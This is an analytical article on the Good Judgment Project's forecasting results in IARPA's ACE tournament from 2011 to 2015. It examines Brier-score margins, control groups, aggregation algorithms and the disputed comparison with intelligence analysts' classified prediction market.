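# The Good Judgment Project's results in the IARPA forecasting tournament, 2011–2015

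## How the tournament measured accuracy, and against whom

The Good Judgment Project (GJP), led by University of Pennsylvania psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was a university research team that won a contest in forecasting world events. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the contest from 2011 to 2015 under its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) program. GJP's reputation rests on a few percentages that measure how far it outperformed other forecasters. It beat a control group by 60% or more, and it also beat rival teams and the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), a classified market in which US intelligence staff traded forecasts. Each percentage compares two average error scores, so its meaning depends on how the scorers computed those averages and whose forecasts GJP was compared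 with.

### What IARPA wanted

Analysts often have to judge the chance of events for which no useful statistics exist. The program's founding document, IARPA's call for proposals *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), started from the established finding that a formula combining many independent judgments tends to beat single experts and groups that deliberate. Two simple methods, a plain average of everyone's probabilities and an ordinary prediction market, had proved hard to improve on. IARPA wanted a method substantially more accurate than either. It thought the most promising approach was to give some forecasters more weight than others, based on, for instance, their past accuracy or style of thinking. It ruled out cash rewards for accuracy.

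IARPA's official web page for the program, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation*, lists five prime contractors: Applied Research Associates, Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group, and the University of California, Berkeley. The Berkeley entry is GJP, whose research contract went jointly to the Universities of Pennsylvania and California. George Mason University (2011) announced a $2.2 million award for a team called DAGGRE, Draper named its team SPADE, and Jacobs advertised on the volunteer site SciStarter for a project called INFORMED. Applied Research Associates ran a public website, Forecasting ACE. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes a passage that counts MIT and the University of Michigan among the defeated rivals. Neither was a prime contractor, but the passage probably refers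 to the Draper team, since Draper is in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the Jacobs team, which worked in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

Each team recruited its own volunteers. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, the teams sent their forecasts every day to an independent evaluator, who scored them once the outcomes were known. Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues add in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model* that each team owed one forecast per question per day and could produce it by any method. The official contest therefore compared the combined forecasts of five teams, and individual volunteers' scores affected it only if a team used them to produce its forecasts.

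A typical question from the first season asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose or leave office as Italy's leader before January 1, 2012. *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Gardner, gives similar examples, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear device before the end of the year. Every question needed a deadline and an outcome that an outsider could check. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that 85 questions counted toward the scores in season one (2011–12) and 114 in season two (2012–13). Most had two possible answers, while some had three to five and others were conditional ("if X happens, will Y?"). They stayed open for an average of 102 days, with a range of 2 to 418. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) counts 498 closed questions in GJP's records by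 the end of season four.

### The Brier score and the margin

IARPA's measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which is a measure of error, so lower is better. For each possible answer, take the probability that the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if that answer came true or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the sum of these squares over all the answers. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong answer. Mellers and colleagues work through a forecaster who puts 90% on an event and so 10% on its not happening:

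- The event happens: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02
- The event does not happen: (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

Someone who knows nothing and says 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.50 whatever the outcome. Blind guessing scores worse when there are more possible answers. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), on a later IARPA program, gives the general formula (C − 1)/C for the score of an uninformed judge who spreads probability evenly over C answers. Kokotajlo puts the average score for guessing this way on the season-two questions at 0.53.

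Exaggerating also worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. Suppose she believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.42 (a 70% chance of scoring 0.18 and a 30% chance of scoring 0.98). If she reports 90%, it worsens to 0.50. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Raw scores need care because many writers use a version that counts only one of the two answers and therefore runs from 0 to 1. Even GJP's leaders have mixed the two versions. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) defines the score as the sum over both answers, but gives 0.16 for a 60% forecast that proves right and 0.36 for one that proves wrong. The paper's formula yields 0.32 and 0.72. On two-answer questions, using the wrong version doesn't change a percentage margin, provided both scores use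 the same scale.

Each question received a score for every day it was open. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, explain that these scores were averaged first over the days of each question, then over all the questions, so a ten-day question counts as much as a 300-day one. Averaging over days rewards teams that reach the right answer early. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens. A team that says 60% for the first 50 days and 90% for the rest averages 0.17, while a team that moves to 90% after ten days averages a better 0.05, although both hold the same forecast at the close. Early forecasts are also harder to get right. In season one, Mellers and colleagues found that untrained volunteers working alone averaged 0.44 on forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.31 on those made in its last.

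The margin is the percentage by which one average score is lower than another. If a control group averages 0.40 and a team averages 0.16, the margin is (0.40 − 0.16) / 0.40, or 60%. Subtracting two teams' margins over the same control group does not give the margin between the teams. If a second team averages 0.32, it beats the control group by 20%, but the first team beats the second by 50%, not 40%.

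### Why an averaged crowd is hard to beat

The comparison also depends heavily on whether the opponent is a typical forecaster or the average forecast of a crowd. If one forecaster says 90%, another says 50%, and the event happens, their scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The average of their two forecasts is 70%, which scores 0.18.

On any two-answer question, the members' average score equals the score of their average forecast plus twice the variance of their forecasts. Here each forecast lies 0.2 from the mean, so the variance is 0.04 and the gap is 0.08. Individual members can still beat the crowd, as the 90% forecaster does, but the members' average score is never better than the crowd's, and the gap grows as their forecasts vary more.

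A team that averaged these two people's forecasts would beat the average forecaster by 31% but only match the averaged crowd. IARPA chose the averaged crowd as its benchmark, which made the contest much harder than a comparison with ordinary individuals. However, the publisher of Tetlock and Gardner's book describes people who forecast with "60% greater" accuracy than "regular forecasters", which, read literally, is the easier comparison.

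### How GJP produced its forecasts

GJP began season one with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. About 1,600 of them took part in what the project later called prediction polls. They stated probabilities directly and updated them when they wished, and a formula combined their forecasts. The remaining 650 or so traded in prediction markets, where a contract pays out if an event happens and its current price serves as the forecast. A price of 70 cents on a one-dollar contract means a 70% probability. GJP paid volunteers a flat sum for taking part, regardless of their accuracy.

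The combining formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records. It then extremized the result, moving it closer to 0 or 1. People who know little about a question sensibly stay near 50%, so averaging their forecasts with those of better-informed people pulls the result toward the middle. Ungar and colleagues corrected for this after averaging, because extremizing each person's forecast first worked much less well. The standard method raises the odds to a power, and their best results came from powers of about three to four. With a power of three, the crowd of two from the example moves from 70% to about 93%. Its score improves from 0.18 to 0.01 if the event happens and worsens from 0.98 to 1.72 if it does not. Extremizing therefore helps only when crowds are too cautious, as they were on ACE's questions.

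After each season, GJP also named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and grouped them in elite teams for the next season. The first 60 worked in five teams of twelve. Extremizing did little to improve their accuracy. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, explained that it helps less when forecasters already know each other's arguments. He said that the same adjustment brought ordinary volunteers almost level with the superforecasters in many cases.

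### The targets and the control group

IARPA set each season's target as a margin over the control group. Tetlock gives the four targets as 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, while the call for proposals lists 20%, 35%, 50% and "50+". Six weeks before that call, Matheny (2010), in *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, had shown prospective applicants a five-year plan with targets that rose above 65%. IARPA may have relaxed the middle targets when it signed the contracts, or Tetlock may have been simplifying from memory. The difference matters little, because the first target is 20% in every version and the fourth is about 50% in both Tetlock's list and the final call.

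The control group is harder to identify. In the call for proposals, IARPA planned for the government's test and evaluation team to recruit a separate set of forecasters, whose unweighted average forecast would be the single yardstick for every team. The case study is consistent with that plan, since it describes all five teams competing against one "benchmark group", but it doesn't indicate who recruited the members.

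*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the control group differently, as forecasters "randomly assigned to a working-alone, no-training condition". This matches one of the twelve conditions in GJP's own season-one experiment, which randomly assigned volunteers to one of three training options (including none) and one of four ways of working (including alone). If this description is accurate, GJP recruited the control group itself and measured its lead against its own volunteers.

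Both control groups seem to have existed. In a chart of season-one errors, Ungar and colleagues show GJP's own control, "our better pool of forecasters", and an "Other Control", a pool they call less good or less involved. They do not say who ran the second group, but one recruited by the government's evaluators would fit. The phrase "official control group", which Kokotajlo quotes from GJP's side, also fits that reading, since a team would be unlikely to call its own untrained volunteers official.

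The most likely explanation is that the government's evaluators recruited the official control group, all five teams competed against it, and the 2014 article confused it with GJP's internal control group. This is an inference. The only direct evidence that the government recruited the group is a plan IARPA wrote more than a year before the first question opened.

What GJP's lead measures depends on who was in the control group. If they were GJP's own untrained volunteers, the lead would reflect only what the project did with its forecasters after recruiting them, which included training, teamwork, markets and algorithms. A lead over a separate and less committed pool would also reflect GJP's success in attracting better forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues attribute roughly 10% of their forecasters' advantage over those in rival programs to recruitment and retention, but they give no such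 estimate for the advantage over the control group.

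## Margins over the control group and rival teams, 2011–2015

In every published account, GJP's error was less than half the control group's, but the reported margins differ, ranging from "more than 50%" to 78%. Only the first two seasons have separate figures.

### The four seasons

Season one ran from September 2011 to April 2012, and GJP treated it largely as an experiment. Some volunteers worked alone and others in teams of up to 25. Mellers and colleagues also tested a "crowd-belief" condition, in which people worked alone but could see the spread of others' forecasts. Teams were the most accurate, followed by the crowd-belief group and then the isolated forecasters. A 45-minute lesson in probability improved accuracy more than a lesson in imagining scenarios.

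In season two, from June 2012 to April 2013, GJP dropped the crowd-belief condition and the separate scenario lesson and reduced its ordinary teams to at most 15 members. It also created the superforecaster teams from the five best performers in each of the twelve season-one conditions. The season began with 1,648 participants, of whom 943 stated probabilities in polls and 705 traded in markets.

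Tetlock and Gardner report that GJP beat the control group by 60% in season one and 78% in season two. Kokotajlo and Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”* both quote the passage containing these figures.

By season three (August 2013 to May 2014), IARPA had dropped the other teams, and GJP took in some of their forecasters. *What I've Learned from the Good Judgment Project* (Campbell, 2015) quotes an April 2014 radio report that GJP had about 3,000 volunteers. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, which draws on an interview with Mellers, reports that radio coverage prompted 20,000 people to sign up for season four (August 2014 to May 2015) and that about 5,000 remained at the end. These numbers are rough. Luckbox also gives 3,000 to 4,000 forecasters for the first two seasons, far more than Mellers and colleagues counted in either, perhaps because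 it adds the two seasons together.

| Season | Forecasters | Scored questions | Main change | Margin over control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2011–12 | 2,246 at the start (Mellers and colleagues) | 85 | Random assignment to twelve conditions | 60% (Tetlock and Gardner) |
| Two, 2012–13 | 1,648 at the start (Mellers and colleagues) | 114 | Superforecaster teams | 78% (Tetlock and Gardner) |
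| Three, 2013–14 | About 3,000 (Campbell) | About 300 with season four | Rival teams gone, some of their forecasters absorbed | No separate figure |
| Four, 2014–15 | About 5,000 at the end (Luckbox) | About 300 with season three | Mass sign-up after radio coverage | No separate figure |

The figure of about 300 questions for the last two seasons comes from subtracting the 199 questions in the first two seasons from the 498 closed questions in GJP's records.

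The record of GJP's lead over the control group in seasons three and four consists of general statements. Tetlock said in 2015 that GJP had beaten IARPA's fourth-year target, a 50% margin, in the first year and every year after. The government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, puts the lead at "more than 70 percent" by the program's end. In a 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues write that GJP's combining formula outperformed other methods in all four years, but they give its lead over the control group only as "as much as 60%". They also write that 86% of GJP's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Tetlock and colleagues had reported both numbers in 2014, before season four began, so the chapter probably repeats an old result.

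The chapter contains one set of scores that reaches into the later seasons, apparently pooling seasons two to four. The average was 0.189 for untrained individuals, 0.136 for members of trained teams and 0.093 for superforecasters. Compared with untrained individuals, superforecasters had 51% less error and members of trained teams had 28% less. The scores seem to use the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, since doubling them puts them within the range that Mellers and colleagues had published for season two on the 0-to-2 scale. The chapter also gives medians of 0.162 for untrained individuals and 0.032 for superforecasters, a gap of 80%, which is almost 30 points wider than the gap between the means. All these scores are for individuals, while the official contest compared combined forecasts.

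### Why the published margins differ

Tetlock and colleagues report that GJP's "best" algorithms beat the control group's simple average by 60% over the first two seasons, while the case study puts the lead after two years at about 70%. Steven Rieber, who managed the program for IARPA, put it at "more than 50%" in an undated statement that doesn't specify the period covered. Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of GJP, quotes him on a web page copied in Longterm Wiki's *The First Championship Season*.

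| Margin over control group | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, then 78% | Seasons one and two separately | Tetlock and Gardner |
| 60% | Seasons one and two together | Tetlock and colleagues |
| About 70% | After two years | *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* |
| More than 70% | By the program's end | *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* |
| More than 50% | Not stated | Rieber, in Longterm Wiki |
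| As much as 60% | Not stated, in a chapter on all four seasons | Mellers and colleagues |

The case study's 70% is consistent with the book's margins of 60% and 78%. If the control group was about equally accurate in both seasons, weighting 60% by 85 questions and 78% by 114 gives a combined margin of 70%. That assumption is reasonable, since GJP's own untrained individuals scored about the same in both. Rieber's "more than 50%" is compatible with everything else in the table and may only mean that GJP had passed the final target.

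The 60% margin reported for both seasons combined is inconsistent with the margins for the individual seasons. A combined margin must lie between those two, and it could be as low as 60% only if the control group had made almost no errors in season two.

The accounts don't establish why the 2014 article gives a smaller lead. The article may have compared GJP with the project's own untrained volunteers, whose average forecast Ungar and colleagues found more accurate than the outside pool's. It may also have scored a different algorithm or repeated the season-one figure. A different set of questions is a less likely cause, because the article counts "more than 200" questions and Mellers and colleagues count 199.

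Mazarr (2016), in *Book Review*, credits the 60% and 78% margins to "top GJP forecasters", whereas the book credits them to the project as a whole.

### The rival teams

Tetlock and colleagues put GJP's lead over the other teams at 40% across the two seasons. The book gives a range of 30% to 70%. Good Judgment Inc's page reports that GJP's lead grew substantially once the superforecaster teams existed, and that in season two the simple median of the superforecasters' forecasts was 35% to 72% more accurate than the other teams'. According to the page, that median was almost indistinguishable from the output of GJP's best algorithm, which also used data from 1,200 other forecasters.

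These figures are hard to reconcile with the 78%. If the control group's error in season two is set at 100, a 78% margin puts GJP's error at 22. If that was 35% lower than the closest rival's, the rival's error was about 34, which is 66% below the control group's and well past IARPA's final target. Yet Tetlock said that the other teams did not beat that target. A 60% margin would remove the conflict, because GJP's error would be 40 and the closest rival's about 62, only 38% below the control group's. Either Tetlock's remark is too broad, or the 78% and the 35% come from comparisons that used different measures.

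There is a similar problem with the case study's claim that GJP's improvement was greater than that of the other four teams combined. If GJP beat the control group by 60% and its rivals by 40%, the average rival beat the control group by 33%, and four such leads add up to far more than 60%. The claim could hold only if GJP's lead over most rivals was much larger than 40%, or if "combined" means something other than a sum.

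All accounts agree that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after season two and funded only GJP for the remaining two years. Tetlock and Gardner attribute the decision to the size of GJP's lead. GJP therefore had no rival teams to beat in seasons three and four, although the 2019 chapter describes it as winning "by a wide margin each year".

Tetlock blamed the losing teams' results on "issues of mismanagement" rather than a lack of research expertise, and said that GJP had a much better project manager. This is the winning team's view, but other accounts also point to practical causes. According to the case study, four of the five teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough forecasters, since the work took about an hour a week. Mellers told Luckbox that GJP had recruited more people than its rivals. Eva Chen, a researcher on a losing team who later joined GJP, recalled in Popular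 Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that her old team had concentrated on elaborate algorithms. GJP, she said, had trained its forecasters, put them in teams and tracked their accuracy before combining their forecasts statistically.

The margin over rivals is a poor measure of how good GJP's techniques were, because a team with the same techniques and too few volunteers might also have lost. Tetlock and colleagues themselves caution against assuming that the winner of such a contest contributes most to science, and they credit rival teams with useful discoveries, including a way to distinguish forecasters who improve a group's accuracy from those who don't.

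### Where the advantage came from

Tetlock and colleagues attribute GJP's advantage to four causes. Recruitment and retention added roughly 10%, training about 10% over no training, and working in teams or markets about 10% over working alone. Better statistical methods, chiefly extremizing, added 35% over an unweighted average.

A combined total of these percentages means little, because each has a different baseline and the gains overlap. Their sum is 65%, close to the reported margins, but error reductions compound, so three cuts of 10% and one of 35% would reduce error by 53%. As the article words it, the 10% for recruitment is also a share of GJP's advantage over rivals rather than a 10% reduction in error. The list omits the superforecaster teams, which Mellers later called GJP's strongest intervention.

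Training lowered individuals' errors by 10% to 12% in the first two seasons, but by only 6% in season three and 7% in season four.

How teams compare with markets depends on how the scorer combines the team members' forecasts. Tetlock and Gardner report that ordinary teams beat the wisdom of the crowd by about 10%, that markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and that superforecaster teams beat markets by 15% to 30%. Elsewhere Tetlock has said that teams and markets performed about equally well. The season-one results of Ungar and colleagues may explain the difference. Markets beat teams when the researchers simply averaged the team members' forecasts, but teams beat markets when the researchers applied GJP's weighting and extremizing.

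*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a similar result from a larger experiment, in which more than 2,400 GJP participants forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls in both seasons. Superforecasters did not contribute to that result because GJP moved them out of the main experiment at the end of each season, as one of the researchers explained in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The case study also reports that polls became more accurate than markets with the help of the algorithms developed under ACE.

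### A worked example from season two

Mellers and colleagues published average scores for three stages in a question's life, using only questions that stayed open for at least a month. These scores allow a direct comparison between superforecasters and untrained people who worked alone.

| When the forecast was made | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' error lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
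| First week | 0.46 | 0.25 | 46% |
| Middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.19 | 51% |
| Last week | 0.26 | 0.07 | 73% |

The percentage margin rises steeply, while the gap in points falls slightly, from 0.21 in the first week to 0.20 in the middle and 0.19 in the last. The percentage rises because everyone's error shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer, so a similar gap is a larger share of the remaining error. A contest with many easy questions can therefore produce a larger percentage margin than one with hard questions, even if the winner's lead in points is the same.

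Like the scores in the 2019 chapter, these are averages of individuals' scores, so the percentages are not official margins, although they look similar.

### How far the margins can be trusted

Nearly all the figures come from GJP's leaders, from a company that sells superforecasters' services, or from the government that paid for the program. None of these accounts gives the two average scores behind an official margin, so outsiders cannot recompute the margin or estimate its uncertainty. The 2014 article also refers to "best" algorithms, and if GJP chose the best of several formulas after seeing the scores, some of that formula's lead was luck.

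Single events can matter in a season of 85 questions. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. GJP's best forecasters began at roughly 20% and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had an average error of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. That error adds only 0.017 to a season's average, but a few such surprises would noticeably change a margin between two low averages.

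The control group was also a limited benchmark, because a 60% lead over the plain average of untrained forecasters does not show that a team would beat experts by the same margin.

Forecasters could choose which questions to answer, and on average they tried 48 in season one and 65 in season two, so someone who picked easy questions would look skilled. Mellers and colleagues corrected for this in their main analysis by comparing each score with other people's scores on the same question, but the raw averages in the table above are uncorrected. Question choice is less of a problem for the official margins because every team had to submit a forecast on every question every day.

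There are also good reasons to believe the lead was real and large. Because an independent evaluator did the scoring, GJP could not revise its forecasts afterward or leave out its failures. GJP also assigned volunteers to conditions at random, which makes its estimates of the effects of training and teamwork much more credible than if volunteers had chosen their own conditions. These effects held under two other scoring rules, one that punishes overconfidence more severely than the Brier score and one that punishes it less severely.

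The superforecasters' later results are further evidence against luck. Their scores did not drift back toward the average the next season, as they should have if chance had put them in the top 2%. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that this happened two years in a row. Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, likewise found that skill was surprisingly consistent among 743 participants over the first two seasons. Tetlock and Gardner put the correlation between forecasters' results in one year and the next at about 0.65.

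However, conditions had changed when the superforecasters repeated their success. GJP had given them a flattering title and able teammates, and they worked far harder than other volunteers. In season two they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and tried 95 questions, compared with 61. Frequent updating improves a score that averages over every day a question is open. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well superforecasters would have done without the label, or how well ordinary forecasters would have done if GJP had called them "late bloomers".

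## The comparison with intelligence analysts, 2013–2015

The best-known claim about GJP is that its forecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by about 30%. That figure appeared in a newspaper column in 2013. It is not a result of the official contest, in which GJP competed against the control group and the rival teams. The only detailed evidence for anything like the 30% figure is an unpublished 2015 study that compared GJP's forecasts with prices on the ICPM.

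### The classified market

In 2010, IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, launched the ICPM on the agencies' classified network, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). Luckbox reports that the market ran on two levels, depending on traders' security clearances. Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* describes intelligence officers using classified information to place bets. They bet play money and competed for places on a leaderboard.

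The ICPM set its prices with the logarithmic market scoring rule, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review from the research consultancy Arb. Under this rule, software always offers to trade and adjusts the price after each purchase, so traders don't have to wait for a colleague to take the other side of the bet. This helps when few people can take part, but a price still reflects only the information that people have traded on.

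Many of the ICPM's members seldom traded. Citing a 2018 presentation, Samotin and colleagues report an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, or about 44 each. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, put the number of regular participants at several hundred. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

The ICPM's questions looked much like ACE's. Stastny and Lehner give a disguised example about whether two armed groups would have a lethal confrontation before January 1, 2014, defined as at least 100 deaths within a week, with at least ten on each side. Administrators usually settled the outcome from BBC, Reuters or Economist reporting, or from at least two independent reports. IARPA could therefore put the same question to the analysts and to GJP's volunteers, and in season three it did so for most questions. Three ACE questions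 with a deadline of May 10, 2014, concerned a new North Korean multistage missile, Russian forces entering Kharkiv, and a significant attack on Israel. According to the U.S. Naval Institute essay that lists these questions, the teams did not know at first that they were also competing against analysts.

Stastny and Lehner compared ICPM prices with the agencies' official judgments, using 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each forecast implied. The market's probabilities were on average 11 percentage points closer to the truth than these estimates.

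If that result holds, the ICPM was a stronger opponent for GJP than the agencies' written reports would have been. However, the readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports' apparent accuracy may depend heavily on who read them. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on their study, also points out that traders could state fine-grained numbers but report writers could not, and that the writers were under far more pressure to account for their judgments.

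### The column and Tetlock's version of it

In "More chatter than needed", his Washington Post column of November 1, 2013, David Ignatius cited "a participant in the project" and wrote that access to highly classified intercepts did not necessarily make analysts' forecasts more accurate. He added that the top forecasters "performed about 30 percent better than the average" for analysts who could read secret data. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment Inc, quote the passage.

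Ignatius described the winners as "top forecasters, drawn from universities and elsewhere". That sounds like the superforecasters, who by then had worked in elite teams for a full season, but it could also mean the leading team in the tournament. "The average" for analysts could be the mean of their individual scores or the score of their combined forecast, which would be much harder to beat. Ignatius did not mention a market, and he reported the margin without scores, dates or the number of questions.

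Superforecasters had an average score of 0.093 in the pooled results of GJP's own experiments for the later seasons. If that was 30% better than the average individual analyst, which is the easier comparison, the analyst would have scored about 0.133, almost the same as the 0.136 of an ordinary volunteer on one of GJP's trained teams. This assumes that the analysts answered similar questions under similar conditions, which the column does not establish.

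Tetlock gave a different account in August 2015, when someone at his Edge class asked how much better his methods were than prediction markets. He said that Ignatius, relying on classified sources, had reported that GJP outperformed a market of professional analysts inside the intelligence community by "25 or 30 percent". Tetlock said he could discuss the comparison only because Ignatius had written about it. In this account, the whole project is compared with a market, rather than the top forecasters with the average analyst.

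Tetlock may have known what was compared and described it more accurately than the column did, or he may have been recalling the column loosely. He added that the margin was about the same as the superforecasters' lead over GJP's own prediction market, a separate result that may have influenced his range. Tetlock and Gardner write in their book that GJP outperformed analysts who had classified data, but they give no figure in that passage, which Slate Star Codex quotes.

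| Account | Who did better | Than whom | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatius, November 2013 | "Top forecasters" | The average for analysts with secret data | About 30% |
| Tetlock, August 2015 | GJP as a whole | A market of analysts with secret data | 25% or 30% |
| Goldstein and colleagues, 2015 | GJP's All Surveys Logit algorithm | The ICPM | 34.7% |

Tetlock also conceded that GJP had not shown that superforecasters could reliably beat "deep-liquid markets", markets with many traders and real money. The ICPM was not large, and its traders did not bet real money.

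### The study by Goldstein and colleagues

Seth Goldstein, a program manager at IARPA, wrote the study with Hartman, Comstock and Baumgarten. It was never published in a journal, and its results are known mainly from accounts by Good Judgment Inc and by technicalities and colleagues. The study covered 139 of the 161 questions in season three. Good Judgment Inc does not know which 139 they were, so its account does not show whether the other 22 would have favored either side.

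The ICPM's average Brier score was about 0.23, and GJP's best algorithm, All Surveys Logit, scored about 0.15. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler give the margin as 34.7%, which agrees with the rounded scores. If the scores use the tournament's 0-to-2 scale, a forecaster who put 66% on the right answer to every yes-or-no question, every day, would score about 0.23, and one who put 73% on it would score about 0.15.

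The available accounts report no significance test for this gap, which totals about 11 points over 139 questions. A forecast of 90% scores 1.6 points better when it is right than when it is wrong, so GJP's lead would have disappeared if seven such forecasts had proved wrong instead of right. That many would be a lot of bad luck, but the questions were not all independent, since several could depend on the same crisis.

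Like GJP's usual formula, All Surveys Logit weighted people's most recent forecasts and then extremized the result. It used forecasts from a selection of people in the prediction polls, which the project called surveys. The weights reflected past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results. The researchers had tuned the amount of extremizing for accuracy.

The "logit" in the name is the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which extremizing is simple multiplication. Suppose three people forecast 60%, 70% and 80%, and the third has a good enough record to count double. Their logits are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, and the weighted average is 1.01, which converts back to 73%. Doubling the average logit to 2.01 raises the forecast to 88%. (The weights and the doubling are invented for illustration.)

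Superforecasters were a small minority of the algorithm's pool. Tim Oliver, who disputed parts of the Arb review in its comment section, counts several dozen of them among thousands of regular forecasters. The study therefore didn't measure how superforecasters alone would have done against the ICPM. The algorithm gave more weight to people with good records, so superforecasters probably influenced the result by more than their share of the pool, but no available account gives the weights.

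Goldstein and colleagues chose All Surveys Logit after seeing the scores, because it was the most accurate GJP method on these questions. One of the Arb reviewers says twenty algorithms were compared. Picking the best of twenty would normally exaggerate its lead. Goldstein and colleagues replied that several other GJP methods came within 2% of its accuracy. A method with 2% more error would still have beaten the ICPM by about 33%, so luck in choosing among the top few methods explains very little of the gap.

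### What happened when GJP used simpler methods

The study also scored two simpler ways of combining GJP's forecasts. GJP's own prediction market did about as well as the ICPM, and the unweighted average of its forecasters did notably worse. No exact scores are reported for either method. Whether GJP beat, matched or lost to the analysts' market therefore depended on how it combined its volunteers' judgments.

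The comparison between the two markets is the fairest test of the people involved, because both groups traded play money under the same pricing rule. GJP's volunteers did no better than the intelligence staff, but they did as well without access to the secret reports the staff could read. This tie supports the column's claim that classified access does not necessarily improve forecasts.

According to Oliver, Goldstein and colleagues offered several possible reasons for All Surveys Logit's lead:

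- GJP paid its forecasters for taking part. Oliver mentions $150 in gift cards for a year's work.
- Analysts may have trusted secret information too much simply because it was secret, a bias that psychologists call the secrecy heuristic.
- GJP had better algorithms for combining forecasts.

The tie between the markets makes the first two explanations less likely to be the main cause. GJP also paid its traders, and they had no secret information to overrate, so either factor should have put GJP's market ahead too. Both could still have mattered if they happened to offset a real benefit from classified information. The algorithm is a better explanation because it was one of the main differences between GJP's winning forecasts and its market's prices.

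Another difference was that GJP's superforecasters contributed to All Surveys Logit in season three but had no prediction market of their own. Part of the lead over the ICPM may therefore have come from better forecasters rather than better statistics.

GJP ran a superforecaster market in season four. Good Judgment Inc's chief data scientist later compared it with All Surveys Logit on the same questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler call this result, together with the season-three margin, the closest available evidence on how a superforecaster market would have done against the ICPM. The evidence is indirect because the two comparisons used different seasons' questions, and failing to find a difference does not prove that two methods are equally accurate.

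### Where the column's figure came from

The dates rule out the study as the source of Ignatius's column, although the two closely resemble each other. Oliver notes that the study's data run from August 1, 2013, to May 9, 2014. The column appeared three months into that period, when, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed, so Ignatius could have seen final scores for at most 27 of them.

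Someone may have shown Ignatius early results from season three. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a 2021 white paper on government forecasting, commented on the review by technicalities and colleagues that someone had leaked information about ACE to the columnist, and that the intelligence community never denied the claim. Ruhl did not say which season the information covered. If it was season three, the figure was unstable, because with 27 questions a single confident miss would change the average by about 0.06, most of the gap that the full study later found.

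Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler suggest season two instead, but stress that they don't know what Ignatius saw. That season had ended in April 2013, and the superforecasters had worked on more than 100 questions, which would fit the column's phrase "top forecasters". The ICPM was also already running. However, no published account compares GJP with the analysts for season two. The two explanations could both be true, since a leak in the fall of 2013 could have consisted of season-two results.

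## How the claim about analysts was repeated, challenged and corrected, 2015–2026

After Goldstein and colleagues found a margin close to the one in Ignatius's column, other writers began citing their study as proof of the column's claim. The study compared an algorithm with a market, but writers described it as a contest between superforecasters and analysts. GJP's own leaders helped spread that version.

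### The 2017 sentence and the 2022 correction

*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of whether superforecasters also do well on laboratory reasoning tasks. In the introduction, Mellers and colleagues cited Goldstein and colleagues as showing that superforecasters had beaten US intelligence analysts by about 30% on the same questions. This misstated both sides of Goldstein's comparison, in which an algorithm that drew mostly on ordinary volunteers' forecasts beat the price on a classified market. Tetlock was a co-author of the 2017 paper, so readers had good reason to trust the claim.

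More accurate versions of the claim were also published. Kokotajlo quoted Tetlock's statement that the project as a whole had beaten a market, and Samotin and colleagues wrote that ACE's forecasts had been more accurate than the ICPM's.

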